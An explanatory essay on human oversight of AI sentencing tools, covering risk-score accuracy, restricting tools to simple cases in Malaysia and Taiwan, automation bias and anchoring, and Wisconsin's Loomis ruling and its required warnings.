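# Limits of human oversight in AI-assisted sentencing: simple-case restrictions and the judge's final decision

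## AI sentencing tools and what a judge's check requires

Courts in several countries use software to advise judges on criminal sentences. A judge in Wisconsin may see a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while a judge in Shanghai may see a prison term suggested from past verdicts. In both places a person still passes the sentence. This arrangement, in which a person makes or approves a decision on which software has advised, is known as a human in the loop. The practice is older than the current interest in AI. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judging, dates Virginia's risk score for sentencing to 2003. A district court in the Chinese city of Zibo introduced sentencing software in 2006, according to *China* (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, 2025).

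### Three kinds of tool

A risk score is a number or a label, such as "high risk", that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. The tool calculates it from a short list of facts, typically age, criminal history, pending charges and employment. Reoffending, or recidivism, usually means a new arrest or conviction here, since researchers cannot count crimes that never reach a police record.

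Most of these scores are simpler than the term "AI" implies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most deployed instruments are simple statistical formulas that give each fact a weight and add up the weights. Judging from outside reconstructions, COMPAS, the commercial score at issue in Wisconsin's *Loomis* case, seems to work roughly this way. The Public Safety Assessment, an American bail tool, has nine factors, and its designers seem to have taken the weights from an ordinary regression and rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working system built on more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

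A sentence recommendation is a proposed sentence or range, usually derived from past sentences in similar cases. In a Chinese drunk-driving case, the judge selects factors such as blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the software displays the average sentence in similar past cases, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The institute's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) describes Malaysia's tool, which works on the same principle, with inputs such as age, occupation, prior record and drug quantity. Others use far more inputs. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) counts over 50 variables in Shanghai's "206" system, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven the accused.

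A risk score forecasts what the defendant will do, while a recommendation is closer to a summary of what other judges have done. If past judges were too harsh on some group of defendants, the recommendation will be too harsh on them as well.

The newest tools are generative AI assistants, such as chatbots, which write text in reply to a request. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, describe JudgeGPT, which they built with Pakistan's judiciary for its trial courts. A judge types a question, the software retrieves material from Pakistani rulings and statutes, and a language model writes an answer based on it. Judges used it mainly for legal research and drafting. Even if such an assistant does not propose a sentence, its summary of the case or the law can influence the one the judge chooses. Its answer to an open legal question is also harder to check than a number, because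 any statement in the text may be wrong. In one survey of US federal judges, over 60 percent had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily (Bloomberg Government, *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, 2026).

### How accurate the risk scores are

Researchers can test risk scores by checking whether the predicted event happens, but no later event can prove that a recommended sentence of eighteen months was the right one.

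The usual grade is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, looked for tests of 11 common tools on new groups of offenders and found 36 studies with 597,665 people. They put most weight on the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no tool developer among the authors. In those, AUCs ran from 0.57 to 0.75. Four tools had enough of these studies to pool:

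| Tool | Studies | Pooled AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) | 6 | 0.64 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Psychopathy Checklist-Revised | 2 | 0.62 | 0.53–0.70 |
| Post Conviction Risk Assessment (US federal) | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Static-99 (sexual reoffending) | 4 | 0.66 | 0.60–0.73 |

An AUC of 0.64 is better than chance, but if you pair a random reoffender with a random non-reoffender, the non-reoffender gets the higher risk score about a third of the time.

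Even these figures may overstate the tools' accuracy. Small studies and studies by a tool's developers tended to report higher AUCs. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 main studies at high risk of bias, partly because many American researchers could not follow people who moved to another state. The rating scale comes from medicine, though, and may be too strict for crime data. Fazel and colleagues also found no eligible studies of two of the 11 tools, including the Nonviolent Risk Assessment that Virginia uses.

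Studies of this type have another gap, which a larger sample would not close. Reoffending can be observed only in people who are free to reoffend, so nobody knows what a prisoner would have done on probation. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people, so a judge cannot learn from it what "high risk" means. That depends partly on calibration, which is whether people with a predicted risk of 10 percent reoffend about 10 percent of the time. Two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99, and in one of them the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as the researchers observed. The meaning of "high risk" also depends on how common the offence is. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives approximate figures for a tool with an AUC of 0.70. A high-risk flag is right about 70 percent of the time when half of all defendants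 reoffend, about 25 percent when one in ten does, and about 10 percent when only three in a hundred do. A flag for a rare violent crime can therefore be wrong for nine in ten of the people flagged, even though the tool ranks people tolerably well.

### The two safeguards

Courts that accept tools of this quality usually rely on two safeguards. The first is to restrict the tool to simple cases, in which the few facts it takes as input should cover most of what matters. For instance, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began with two offences, drug possession and rape (The Star, *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing*, 2020).

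The other safeguard leaves the final decision to a judge, for two reasons that people often treat as one. The first is that a judge can catch a mistake in the individual case. In GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, the Malaysian judge Abang Iskandar argues that judges may disregard the software's recommendation because its parameters may leave out whatever is unique to the case. The second is that a judge can answer for the result. China's top judge, Zhang Jun, gave this reason in March 2026 when he told the national legislature that AI must stay "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, as Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports.

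A judge who signs every recommendation unread is still fully responsible for the sentences, which is all the second reason requires, but she catches no errors. Whether the safeguard also corrects errors depends on what she can contribute that the software lacks.

### Recorded facts, unrecorded facts and noise

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the information in a case into three parts. Recorded facts (X) are the data that go into the tool, such as age, charges and prior convictions. Unrecorded facts (U) are relevant things that only the judge can take into account; their examples are expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo. Noise (ε) is whatever sways the judge but carries little information about the defendant, such as his demeanour or her own fatigue. The tool's prediction is then a function of X alone, f(X), while the judge's is g(X, U, ε).

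The judge has the advantage of U, but noise, ε, makes her predictions less accurate. She may also weigh the same facts differently on different days, while a formula applies the same weights every time. Adding a judge improves the prediction only if U helps more than noise and inconsistency hurt.

In a hypothetical case, a 24-year-old with two earlier theft convictions and no job on file pleads guilty to burgling a shop. Of every 100 people with this record, 40 reoffend within two years, and the court's software labels him high risk. The judge is considering diversion, meaning a sentence such as probation instead of jail or prison. At the hearing, a clinic confirms that he has spent four months in drug treatment, which the tool does not use as an input. If only 20 in 100 people with his record and treatment history reoffend within two years, the judge corrects the tool by lowering her estimate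 of his risk and ordering probation.

Suppose instead that there is no clinic, and the judge orders probation because the defendant's good suit and fluent speech make him seem low risk. If 40 in 100 well-spoken people with his record still reoffend, she has replaced a fair estimate with a worse one. She can also overestimate his risk by treating the two old convictions as an extra reason for concern when the score already includes them.

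These departures may feel the same to the judge. Remorse is listed as a useful fact and demeanour as noise, yet judges rely heavily on demeanour when they look for remorse. Evidence from bail rather than sentencing decisions suggests that some judges separate useful facts from noise better than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. In that study, the judges who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

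Two qualifications apply at sentencing. First, judges also punish and deter, so the judge might accept the 40 percent estimate and still order probation because the burglary was trivial. She would be deciding that something else matters more, without correcting the score. Second, a case is simple, on this account, when the recorded facts contain nearly everything relevant, so a judge has least to add in simple cases. The more successfully a court confines its tool to these cases, the less it should expect from the judge's review beyond catching a wrong entry in the data.

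### What a real check needs

The burglary case shows most of what a judge's check requires. The judge needed information that the tool lacked, in this case the clinic's report. If she reads only the file the score was based on, she can spot a typing error or disagree with the tool's weights, but she has no new facts.

She also needed a way to recognise the error, such as a list of inputs showing that drug treatment was not included. A judge who sees only the words "high risk" cannot tell whether the score already reflects the treatment. Experience may not make up for this missing information, because judges get little feedback on their predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that in laboratory experiments, laypeople who learned at once whether each prediction was right did fairly well against an algorithm, while studies without such feedback found considerably poorer human accuracy.

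A judge's check also takes time. Judges in Shenzhen, who work with an AI system, handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, according to Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. The figure covers all kinds of cases and does not show that anyone read carelessly, but at about three cases per working day, a judge would have to find time for any review that takes an hour.

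Even a judge who has time to check the software's recommendation needs a reason to do so. If a lenient departure from it can end in a scandal and agreement never does, agreeing is safer. Wu and Lin found in their fieldwork at Shanghai's prosecution service that the system's complexity gave people an excuse to pass the blame for sentencing errors. Their findings concern prosecutors, but judges who can point to the same output have the same excuse.

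Finally, a judge must be able to depart from the tool's recommendation in practice as well as on paper. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that the high court of Jiangsu province in China runs a platform that compares the judge's sentence with the predicted one and issues a warning when the gap exceeds a fixed threshold. The judge may still depart, but according to the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), such alerts discourage nuanced reasoning, and judges start from the recommended outcome and look for precedents to support it.

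Theorists of human oversight in general have reached a similar list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the power to depart from the tool's output. Epistemic access covers the extra information and the means to recognise an error. Fitting intentions are the will to do the job properly, which a reason to look helps to sustain. Self-control, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes as acting autonomously and staying attentive, is hard to maintain without time. On this account all four conditions are necessary, so a court that supplies only three has not secured effective oversight.

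### How the check fails

An override is a judge's decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Rubber-stamping is approving recommendations without independent assessment. A high rate of agreement does not prove rubber-stamping, because a judge may independently decide on eighteen months before seeing that the tool recommends the same sentence.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and so to miss its errors. Anchoring is the tendency for a number seen earlier to influence a later numerical judgment, such as a prison term. It can affect even a judge who checks the output carefully and disagrees with it. Suppose a judge who would have given 24 months unaided sees a recommendation of 36, rejects it as too harsh and settles on 30. Court statistics would record an override, even though the recommendation added six months to the sentence.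 Wu and Lin report that Shanghai prosecutors who saw the system's figure first found it very hard to move away from it, even when the facts might have justified a different one.

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. A judge who distrusts all scores will depart from sound ones as well as bad ones, and she will look independent to anyone who counts only overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the field evidence so far does not point to over-reliance, although legal writers have worried more about automation bias. They find that judges override the tools often and that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. That evidence comes overwhelmingly from American risk scores, so it is a weak guide to how judges treat a proposed prison term or a drafted judgment.

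## Restricting the tools to simple cases

A case is simple if the form covers nearly everything relevant to the sentence. A court cannot know this before the hearing, so it has to use some visible feature of the case as a stand-in. The restriction works only as well as that feature indicates how much relevant information the form omits.

### Where to draw the line

Jurisdictions usually use the offence to decide which cases are simple. Malaysia began with drug possession and rape, Taiwan chose drink-driving and assisting fraud, and Virginia limits its risk score to nonviolent felonies. Such a rule is easy to apply because the offence is on the charge sheet, but people commit the same offence in very different circumstances. Malaysia's chief justice, Wan Ahmad Farid, gave two examples in an interview with reporters, including Malay Mail (2025): a serial thief facing his eleventh charge, and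 someone who steals to feed a hungry baby. He thought that only a human judge could weigh such factors. That seems right for the parent, because the tool's form would have no place for the baby, but a tool with a field for criminal history does take a long record into account. Both defendants face a theft charge, so a rule based on the offence would not separate their cases.

A court can instead limit the tool to minor offences, where mistakes do less harm. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Mohd Nizam, 2021), a law dissertation, proposes a sentencing tool for New Zealand that would start with common low-level offences, such as traffic offences, and move to more serious ones only if the pilot went well. *A Line in the Sand* (Adler, Antoine and Varshney), a policy brief for the Center for Justice Innovation in New York, is much stricter. It would confine AI to the lowest-risk settings and decisions, and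 it calls for a moratorium on any use in criminal justice that affects a person's liberty. Before trial, software could help a case manager find housing or services for a defendant but could not help decide whether to detain him. The moratorium would also cover a tool that recommends ten months in prison for drug possession, however routine the case.

Restricting the tools to low-stakes cases makes sense as a way to limit harm, but low stakes don't make a case simple. A small theft can have a more complicated story behind it than a large one. Low-stakes cases also attract less scrutiny. Hamid Ismail, the defence lawyer in the first Malaysian cases, said many lawyers would not challenge a sentence that followed the software's recommendation (*Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia*, Thomson Reuters Foundation, carried by BusinessLIVE, 2022).

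The tools could also be restricted to cases with a guilty plea. A plea settles whether the defendant committed the offence and often removes any dispute about the main facts. Mohd Nizam proposes trying the software first where a New Zealand judge gives a "sentence indication", which tells a defendant roughly what sentence would follow a guilty plea. But a plea doesn't establish why the defendant committed the offence or what he has done since, and much of the mitigation depends on those facts.

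The plea also depends partly on the tool. At the first Malaysian hearing, the accused heard the likely sentence and could then keep or withdraw his plea. Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020) reports that David Wong, then chief judge of Sabah and Sarawak, considered this an improvement because the accused could make an informed decision. He has a point, but a defendant who accepts a predictable nine months to avoid the risk of a trial turns a contested case into a simple one. If the court uses the software only for guilty pleas, the software's recommendation therefore helps determine which cases it handles.

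Some courts look at the amount of past data. One eccentric judge can shift the average when there are only a few earlier sentences, but not when there are thousands. More data helps the tool better describe what judges usually do, but it does not help with facts that the records omit, which may include remorse. A large dataset may also include old judgments. Taiwan's developers used rulings from as far back as 1996, and the Malaysian human rights lawyer Charles Hector Fernandez told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that sentences change with the times and with public opinion.

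The last option is to let the software sort the cases by withholding a recommendation when similar past cases are few or their sentences far apart. The legal scholar Vincent Chiao proposes a partial version, which Mohd Nizam adopts. The judge would see a predicted sentence and the range of sentences within one standard deviation of the average, so she could tell from a wide range that her colleagues had disagreed about such cases. This has the advantage of working case by case, but the software can calculate its confidence only from the recorded facts. The parent who stole food looks like any other first-time shoplifter, and because past sentences for first-time shoplifters lie close together, the software reports high confidence. The judge therefore gets no warning when the facts that make a case unusual are missing from the record, which is when she most needs one.

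Restrictions can also apply to the task instead of the type of case. In a Taiwanese thesis, *The Limits of Generative AI in the Drafting of Judicial Documents*, Liu (2026) proposes a traffic-light scheme for generative AI. Red covers the core of a judgment, which is how the judge reaches a conviction, finds the facts and applies the law. Liu would ban the software entirely for this work. Green covers standardised paperwork for enforcing judgments, with a person confirming the result. In between, a court could use the software if a person must review the output, others can trace how it was produced, and nobody enters non-public case material. Some AI laws similarly exempt tools that perform only narrow tasks. This kind of rule avoids having to guess which defendants are ordinary, but it rules out sentence recommendations altogether.

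### The tool in Sabah and Sarawak

Malaysia offers an example of a court choosing cases for a sentencing tool mainly by data. Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, have their own chief judge. Free Malaysia Today's *Courts go high-tech with AI to ensure consistency in sentencing* (2020) reports that Richard Malanjum, who has held that office, raised the idea of sentencing software at the opening of the 2019 legal year. Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the state government, built the software. Members of the courts' AI committee told Mohd Nizam that the work took about six months, from collecting data to consulting court users. They said the model was confidential, but the judiciary hoped to own it one day so that defendants could see how it worked.

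A magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, first used the tool on 19 February 2020. It drew on cases the two states' courts had decided between 2014 and 2019. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think-tank, called those five years of data "somewhat limited" by international standards, BusinessLIVE reports.

Accounts of the inputs differ. New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020) mentions the section of the law, age, employment and socio-economic data. Abang Iskandar, a later chief judge of the two states, listed employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals in his interview with GovInsider. He probably meant past convictions, because Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026), an entry in an Oxford University survey of AI in criminal justice, lists prior criminal record instead. That entry also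 includes the quantity of drugs. The courts chose these inputs in advance. The AI committee told Mohd Nizam that it had identified the factors lawyers plead most often in drug cases, so the form leaves out uncommon factors by design.

Sarawak Information Systems removed race from the variables to reduce bias. The Khazanah institute thought such steps valuable but insufficient. Nationality and occupation remained on the form, and where they correlate with ethnicity, the software can still pick up part of any past difference in treatment. Deleting a variable also does not change the sentences in the database.

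### Is rape a simple case?

Abang Iskandar told GovInsider that the courts chose drug possession and sexual offences because so much data was available. Drug possession cases might be simple as well as well documented, because their central facts, the type and weight of the drug, can be measured and many defendants plead guilty.

It is hard to see why rape would count as a simple case. The sentence ought to depend on the violence, the injuries, the victim's age, any abuse of trust and the effect on the victim's life. None of these appears in the published lists of inputs, though the lists may be incomplete. Such facts would be hard to capture on a form anyway, because a judge has to assess them from testimony and medical evidence, and two cases with the same boxes ticked could differ enormously. Rape is also too serious to pass the test of seriousness, and a guilty plea would settle only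 a small part of what the judge needs to know. The only argument for including it is the number of past cases, which has little to do with whether a case is simple.

### From two offences to twenty, and back

The sources disagree about which offences the tool covered. According to reports of the launch, including The Star's, the tool in both states covered drug possession under section 12(2) of the Dangerous Drugs Act and rape under section 376 of the Penal Code. Abang Iskandar later said it covered drug possession in Sabah, and rape and sexual assault in Sarawak. In August 2021, the AI committee told Mohd Nizam that the tool was available only for drug possession.

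The first two accounts are consistent if the courts announced both offences for the whole region and then used the tool mainly for one of them in each state. The committee's statement is harder to reconcile with them. The Khazanah institute's analysis of decided cases included rape cases, so the courts did use the tool for rape at some point. Perhaps they had paused that use by the summer of 2021, but nobody seems to have announced it.

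The tools' spread to Peninsular Malaysia, where most Malaysians live, is just as hard to follow. In July 2021 the chief registrar's office of the Federal Court announced a phased introduction in the Sessions and Magistrates' Courts there, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. Courts in Kuala Lumpur began using the tool around the same time for 20 types of crime, BusinessLIVE reports, and a magistrate there consulted it in an assault case that year. The federal authorities planned to finish their nationwide trial of the tool by the end of April 2022. In 2025 the University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* described the tools as "now being gradually introduced" on the peninsula. But in December 2025 the chief justice said that the judiciary was still exploring their use there, while magistrates and Sessions Court judges in Sabah and Sarawak were already using them.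 He is in the best position to know, so the peninsular courts most likely did run a trial with about 20 offences in 2021 and 2022 but never made the tool part of regular practice.

That trial should worry anyone planning a restriction. The courts had started with drug possession and rape because those offences had the most data, so by their own standard other offences were weaker candidates. Yet the list grew tenfold in about a year and a half. The recommendations were also still based on sentences from Sabah and Sarawak, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. A magistrate in Kuala Lumpur therefore saw what judges on Borneo had done, which might not match the practice of her own court. The Bar Council, which represents lawyers on the peninsula, complained that it had received no guidelines and that criminal lawyers had had no chance to comment.

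The Blavatnik School of Government found no AI-specific rules for Malaysian criminal proceedings as of July 2026. A bill that would require testing and human oversight for high-risk AI should reach parliament in early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). For now, the courts set the tool's limits and can widen them without anyone else's approval.

### What Malaysian judges did with the recommendations

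The Khazanah institute found that judges followed the recommendation in a third of the cases it analysed from Sabah and Sarawak. BusinessLIVE, which reports the finding, does not give the number of cases or explain how close a sentence had to be to the recommendation to count as following it. If the analysis comes from the institute's 2020 report on the tool, it covers less than the first year. The finding is a reason to doubt that magistrates were approving every recommendation at that stage, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many cases the institute analysed.

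The judges' reasons for departing from the recommended sentences are more informative than how often they did so. Some judges reduced the sentence because of mitigating factors, which is the kind of correction that leaving the final decision to a judge is meant to allow. Others increased it because they thought the recommendation was too weak a deterrent. A judge who does this disagrees with her colleagues' past sentences. Another judge might not, so these departures can bring back the inconsistency that the courts bought the tool to reduce.

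Four individual cases have become public with their numbers:

| Case | Offence | Recommendation | Sentence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Denis* (2020) | Possession of 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | High Court reduced the sentence without explanation |
| Second defendant, same day | Possession of 0.16 g of methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months | Not known |
| *Adrian Kheung* (2021) | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of RM800–1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | Not known |
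| *Sukerdi* (2025) | Possession of 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | High Court upheld the sentence |

Both departures were increases over the recommended sentence. In *Denis* the magistrate wanted to deter the defendant and others from offending. The defendant was a 43-year-old father of seven, and his lawyer had asked for less than five months. None of the published lists of inputs includes children, so only the magistrate could weigh this fact. It is unclear whether she did, but any effect it had was smaller than that of deterrence. The High Court then reduced her sentence without giving a reason, so later magistrates cannot tell whether she had been wrong to exceed the recommendation, wrong about deterrence or wrong to use the software at all.

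The recommendations look odd together, because the man with 0.16 grams got a shorter recommended sentence than Denis, who had 0.01 grams. Denis was already serving eight months for another drug offence, and his record may have raised the figure. But a magistrate who sees only "10 months" cannot check whether it did.

In *Sukerdi*, the defendant argued on appeal that the ten-month sentence recommended by the software was excessive. The High Court in Sandakan found that the magistrate had applied the right sentencing principles and considered everything relevant. This is an ordinary standard for appeals, but it cannot show whether the magistrate would have chosen ten months without seeing the software's recommendation.

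### The constitutional objection

Hamid Ismail represented both defendants on the first day, and he objected to the tool before the magistrate sentenced Denis. He argued that the court should consider only the material before it, and that using the software breached two articles of the Federal Constitution. Article 5(1) forbids depriving anyone of life or liberty except in accordance with law, and article 8(1) guarantees equality before the law. He accepted that the magistrate could ignore the recommendation but feared that it would influence her anyway, which is the worry about anchoring. She answered that the software would help her decide and that its data reflected both sides' arguments, and she went ahead.

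The equality argument applies to the restriction as well as the tool. In February 2020 the tool produced a recommendation for a defendant in Kota Kinabalu but not for one in Kuala Lumpur on the same charge. Any pilot has this problem, and supporters can reply that the tool is meant to promote equal treatment. Wong declined to take a side at the time, saying that nobody would know whether the tool was constitutional until someone tested it in court. The unexplained reduction in *Denis* did not settle the question. Two years later, Hamid still called the practice unconstitutional, arguing that the criminal procedure code does not provide for it.

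### Taiwan's draft judgments

Taiwan had a better argument than Malaysia for its choice of offences, because its reasons concerned the content of the cases, while Malaysia's concerned the size of its files. In 2023 the Judicial Yuan, which runs Taiwan's courts, announced a system that would draft criminal judgments. Chunghwa Telecom had built it on a language model and trained it with judgments from 1996 to 2021. According to *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*, a November 2023 account by the law firm Winkler Partners, the Judicial Yuan picked drink-driving and assisting fraud because the facts are relatively simple and the judgment deals with a single charge.

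The judge would first select guilty or not guilty, confession or denial, the articles of law that apply, and whether to take the facts from the indictment. The software would then write the whole judgment, including the facts, the reasoning and the sentence. The judge could accept or change it, so she would formally still decide everything. But the options that Winkler Partners lists include no mitigating facts, so the sentence would reflect a typical drink-driver unless she added those facts to the draft herself. A finished text that already contains reasons may also be harder for her to question than a bare number.

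The Judicial Yuan said it wanted to save judges time. Drink-driving accounted for 40,800 prosecutions in 2020 (21.4 percent of criminal cases) and 29,802 in 2021 (17.9 percent), according to Winkler Partners. An unnamed source told the Taipei Times (2023) that a criminal judge's monthly load had risen from 56.1 cases in 2013 to 59.67 in 2022, and that a quarter of these were drink-driving cases.

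As in Malaysia, the officials planned to widen the scope quickly. ChinaTalk's *Taiwan's AI Courts + Taipei Meetup Sept 5* reported that if the September launch went well, drug cases would follow by December and civil claims the year after. This time critics objected before the launch. Some legislators feared a "guilty judgement generator". The Taiwan Bar Association, the Judicial Reform Foundation and other groups wanted the Judicial Yuan to explain first how it would prevent mistaken and biased rulings, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. The Judicial Yuan postponed the pilot to November and limited it to drink-driving cases in two district courts, Shilin and Tainan. It has since put the system on hold, according to Liu. Taiwan therefore offers no evidence on how well judges would have checked the drafts, but it does show that outsiders can keep a restriction in place if they learn of the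 plans in time.

### Why simple cases get the least checking

In a hypothetical year with 1,000 drug possession cases, 40 involve a mitigating fact that the form does not record, such as the defendant having started treatment or having held the drug for a violent partner. The form is complete in the other 960. Most people would call drug possession a well-chosen category.

If the judges notice 90 percent of the 40 hidden facts, they miss 4. If they notice half, they miss 20. Five times as many defendants then receive a sentence that doesn't account for an important fact, even though the tool, the restriction and the judges' formal powers are the same.

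In a messier category, 200 of 1,000 cases might contain such a fact. If the judges expect complications and notice 90 percent of these facts, they miss 20. Moving the tool from this category to the simple one would reduce the number of hidden facts by four fifths, to 40. But if the judges relaxed and noticed only 50 percent of them, they would still miss 20, and the restriction would not have helped the defendants.

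Judges will probably become less vigilant in simple cases. Only one case in 25 in this category contains anything to find, so a magistrate can go for days without finding anything. She also has little time for each case, because courts use the software on high-volume offences to save time. Abang Iskandar told GovInsider that reading the past decisions submitted in a case takes at least an hour, while the software needs a few minutes. But the judge also used that hour to form her own view of what similar offenders had received. Lee Ho-sun, a law professor in Seoul, writes in The Korea Times that AI could take over routine cases and free judges for difficult trials, but that judges who verify its output at first may stop doing so as they grow used to it.

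Junior magistrates handle many of these cases, and Hamid Ismail thinks they may defer to the software because they are junior. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he told the Thomson Reuters Foundation. The Khazanah analysis found a high rate of departures, which is evidence against his view for the early period, when the tool was new and the chief judge sat in the courtroom to watch its first use. It is not known whether the rate stayed high in later years.

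A court would struggle to see the problem in its own statistics. If judges in the hypothetical depart from the recommendation only when they notice a hidden fact, careful judges agree with the software in 96.4 percent of cases and careless judges in 98 percent, a difference that would alarm few administrators.

The remedy need not take much time. Suppose that asking every defendant one open question about anything the form leaves out takes five minutes and raises detection of hidden facts from 50 to 90 percent. Over 1,000 cases, the question would take about 83 hours and uncover 16 more hidden facts, or roughly five hours for each. When the recommendation is ten months in prison, five hours of court time seems reasonable, although it reduces the savings that justified the tool.

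### The argument from consistency

Supporters of the tools can answer that focusing on 40 cases neglects the other 960. Wong said that courts everywhere hear the same complaint that one defendant gets a year and another gets only a fine. In routine cases the judge has no extra facts, so sentences differ between judges mostly because of temperament, and a common starting point removes a disparity that nobody would defend.

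Extending the hypothetical shows how strong this reply is. Suppose that without the tool, sentences in the 960 ordinary cases differ by an average of two months from what the judges as a group would consider right, and that the tool halves this gap. The tool then removes 960 months of arbitrary variation. About half of that variation favoured the defendants, so the tool prevents about 480 months of unjustified prison time. If each hidden fact should have taken four months off the sentence, inattentive judges add 64 months of unjustified prison time by missing the 16 additional facts. On these invented figures, the court should keep the tool even if its judges are careless.

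But the benefit arises only if judges move towards the recommendation. If the Khazanah figure is typical, judges in Sabah and Sarawak departed from it in two cases out of three, and it is still unclear whether sentences there became more alike. The calculation also holds only if the group's view is right. If past sentences for possession were all a month too long, the tool would make the error harder to notice, because everyone would get the same sentence. Chiao expects the software to learn from judges' departures, but if judges stop departing, it will learn mostly from its own recommendations.

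Mohd Nizam favours such a tool mainly for its efficiency, but worries that consistency achieved this way may leave too little room for the individual. To address this, the proposal would let judges depart from the recommendation in unusual cases if they give reasons. Chiao thinks that this requirement would prevent rubber-stamping, but it may well encourage it, since a judge who agrees with the software has nothing to write. A court could remove that incentive by asking for brief written reasons either way, or by taking a case out of the tool's scope as soon as either side raises a relevant fact that the form has no field for. The 960 ordinary defendants would keep whatever they gain from consistency. Whether the tool was used for the other 40 would then depend on the facts of their cases, provided that someone asked about those facts before the recommendation appeared on the screen.

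## Warning judges about a tool's limits

Courts can warn judges about a tool's weaknesses. Wisconsin has required such warnings since *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in which the state's Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS scores at sentencing on condition that written cautions came with them. Two experiments have tested these warnings, and few other safeguards in this field have been tested experimentally.

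### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in La Crosse believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. Loomis said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but under Wisconsin's rules the judge could still consider them.

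Before sentencing, a corrections officer wrote a background report on Loomis and attached his COMPAS results, which showed three risks as bars on a scale from one to ten: misconduct before trial, any reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The judge, Scott Horne, ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools. He called Loomis "extremely high risk to re-offend" and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

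Loomis asked for a new sentence, arguing that the score had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, in three ways. He could not check whether his sentence rested on accurate information, because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treats the formula as a trade secret. He also argued that the score violated his right to an individualized sentence because it described a group, and that it improperly took his sex into account.

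The justices rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, they pointed out that the report listed 21 questions and their answers, such as Loomis's 12 earlier arrests, and that he could have corrected any mistake. On sex, they reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored the difference would misjudge both. They also said Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on his sex in sentencing him.

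To keep sentencing individual, they expected trial judges to exercise discretion with each defendant, just as corrections staff should disregard scores that don't fit the person. The corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with about 10 percent of scores. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts that Indiana's supreme court had approved risk scores on similar grounds in 2010.

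Horne's use of his own discretion was another reason the justices upheld the sentence. He said at a later hearing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the justices concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". Horne may well have been right, but a judge who had been anchored by a score would probably not notice.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, so the ruling stands in Wisconsin.

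### What the ruling bars and requires

Wisconsin judges may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider the score when deciding whether a defendant can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor. They may also consider it when setting the conditions of probation and when diverting low-risk defendants who would otherwise go to prison. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

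Judges probably cannot keep the permitted and forbidden uses apart. Diverting a defendant because his score is low is a decision about whether to imprison him. If another defendant goes to prison because his score was too high for diversion, the score has affected that decision too. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, but a judge can satisfy that test by choosing her words carefully.

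Every background report that contains a COMPAS score must also list these limits on its use and give five warnings:

- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately label minority offenders as higher risk.
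- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools also need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
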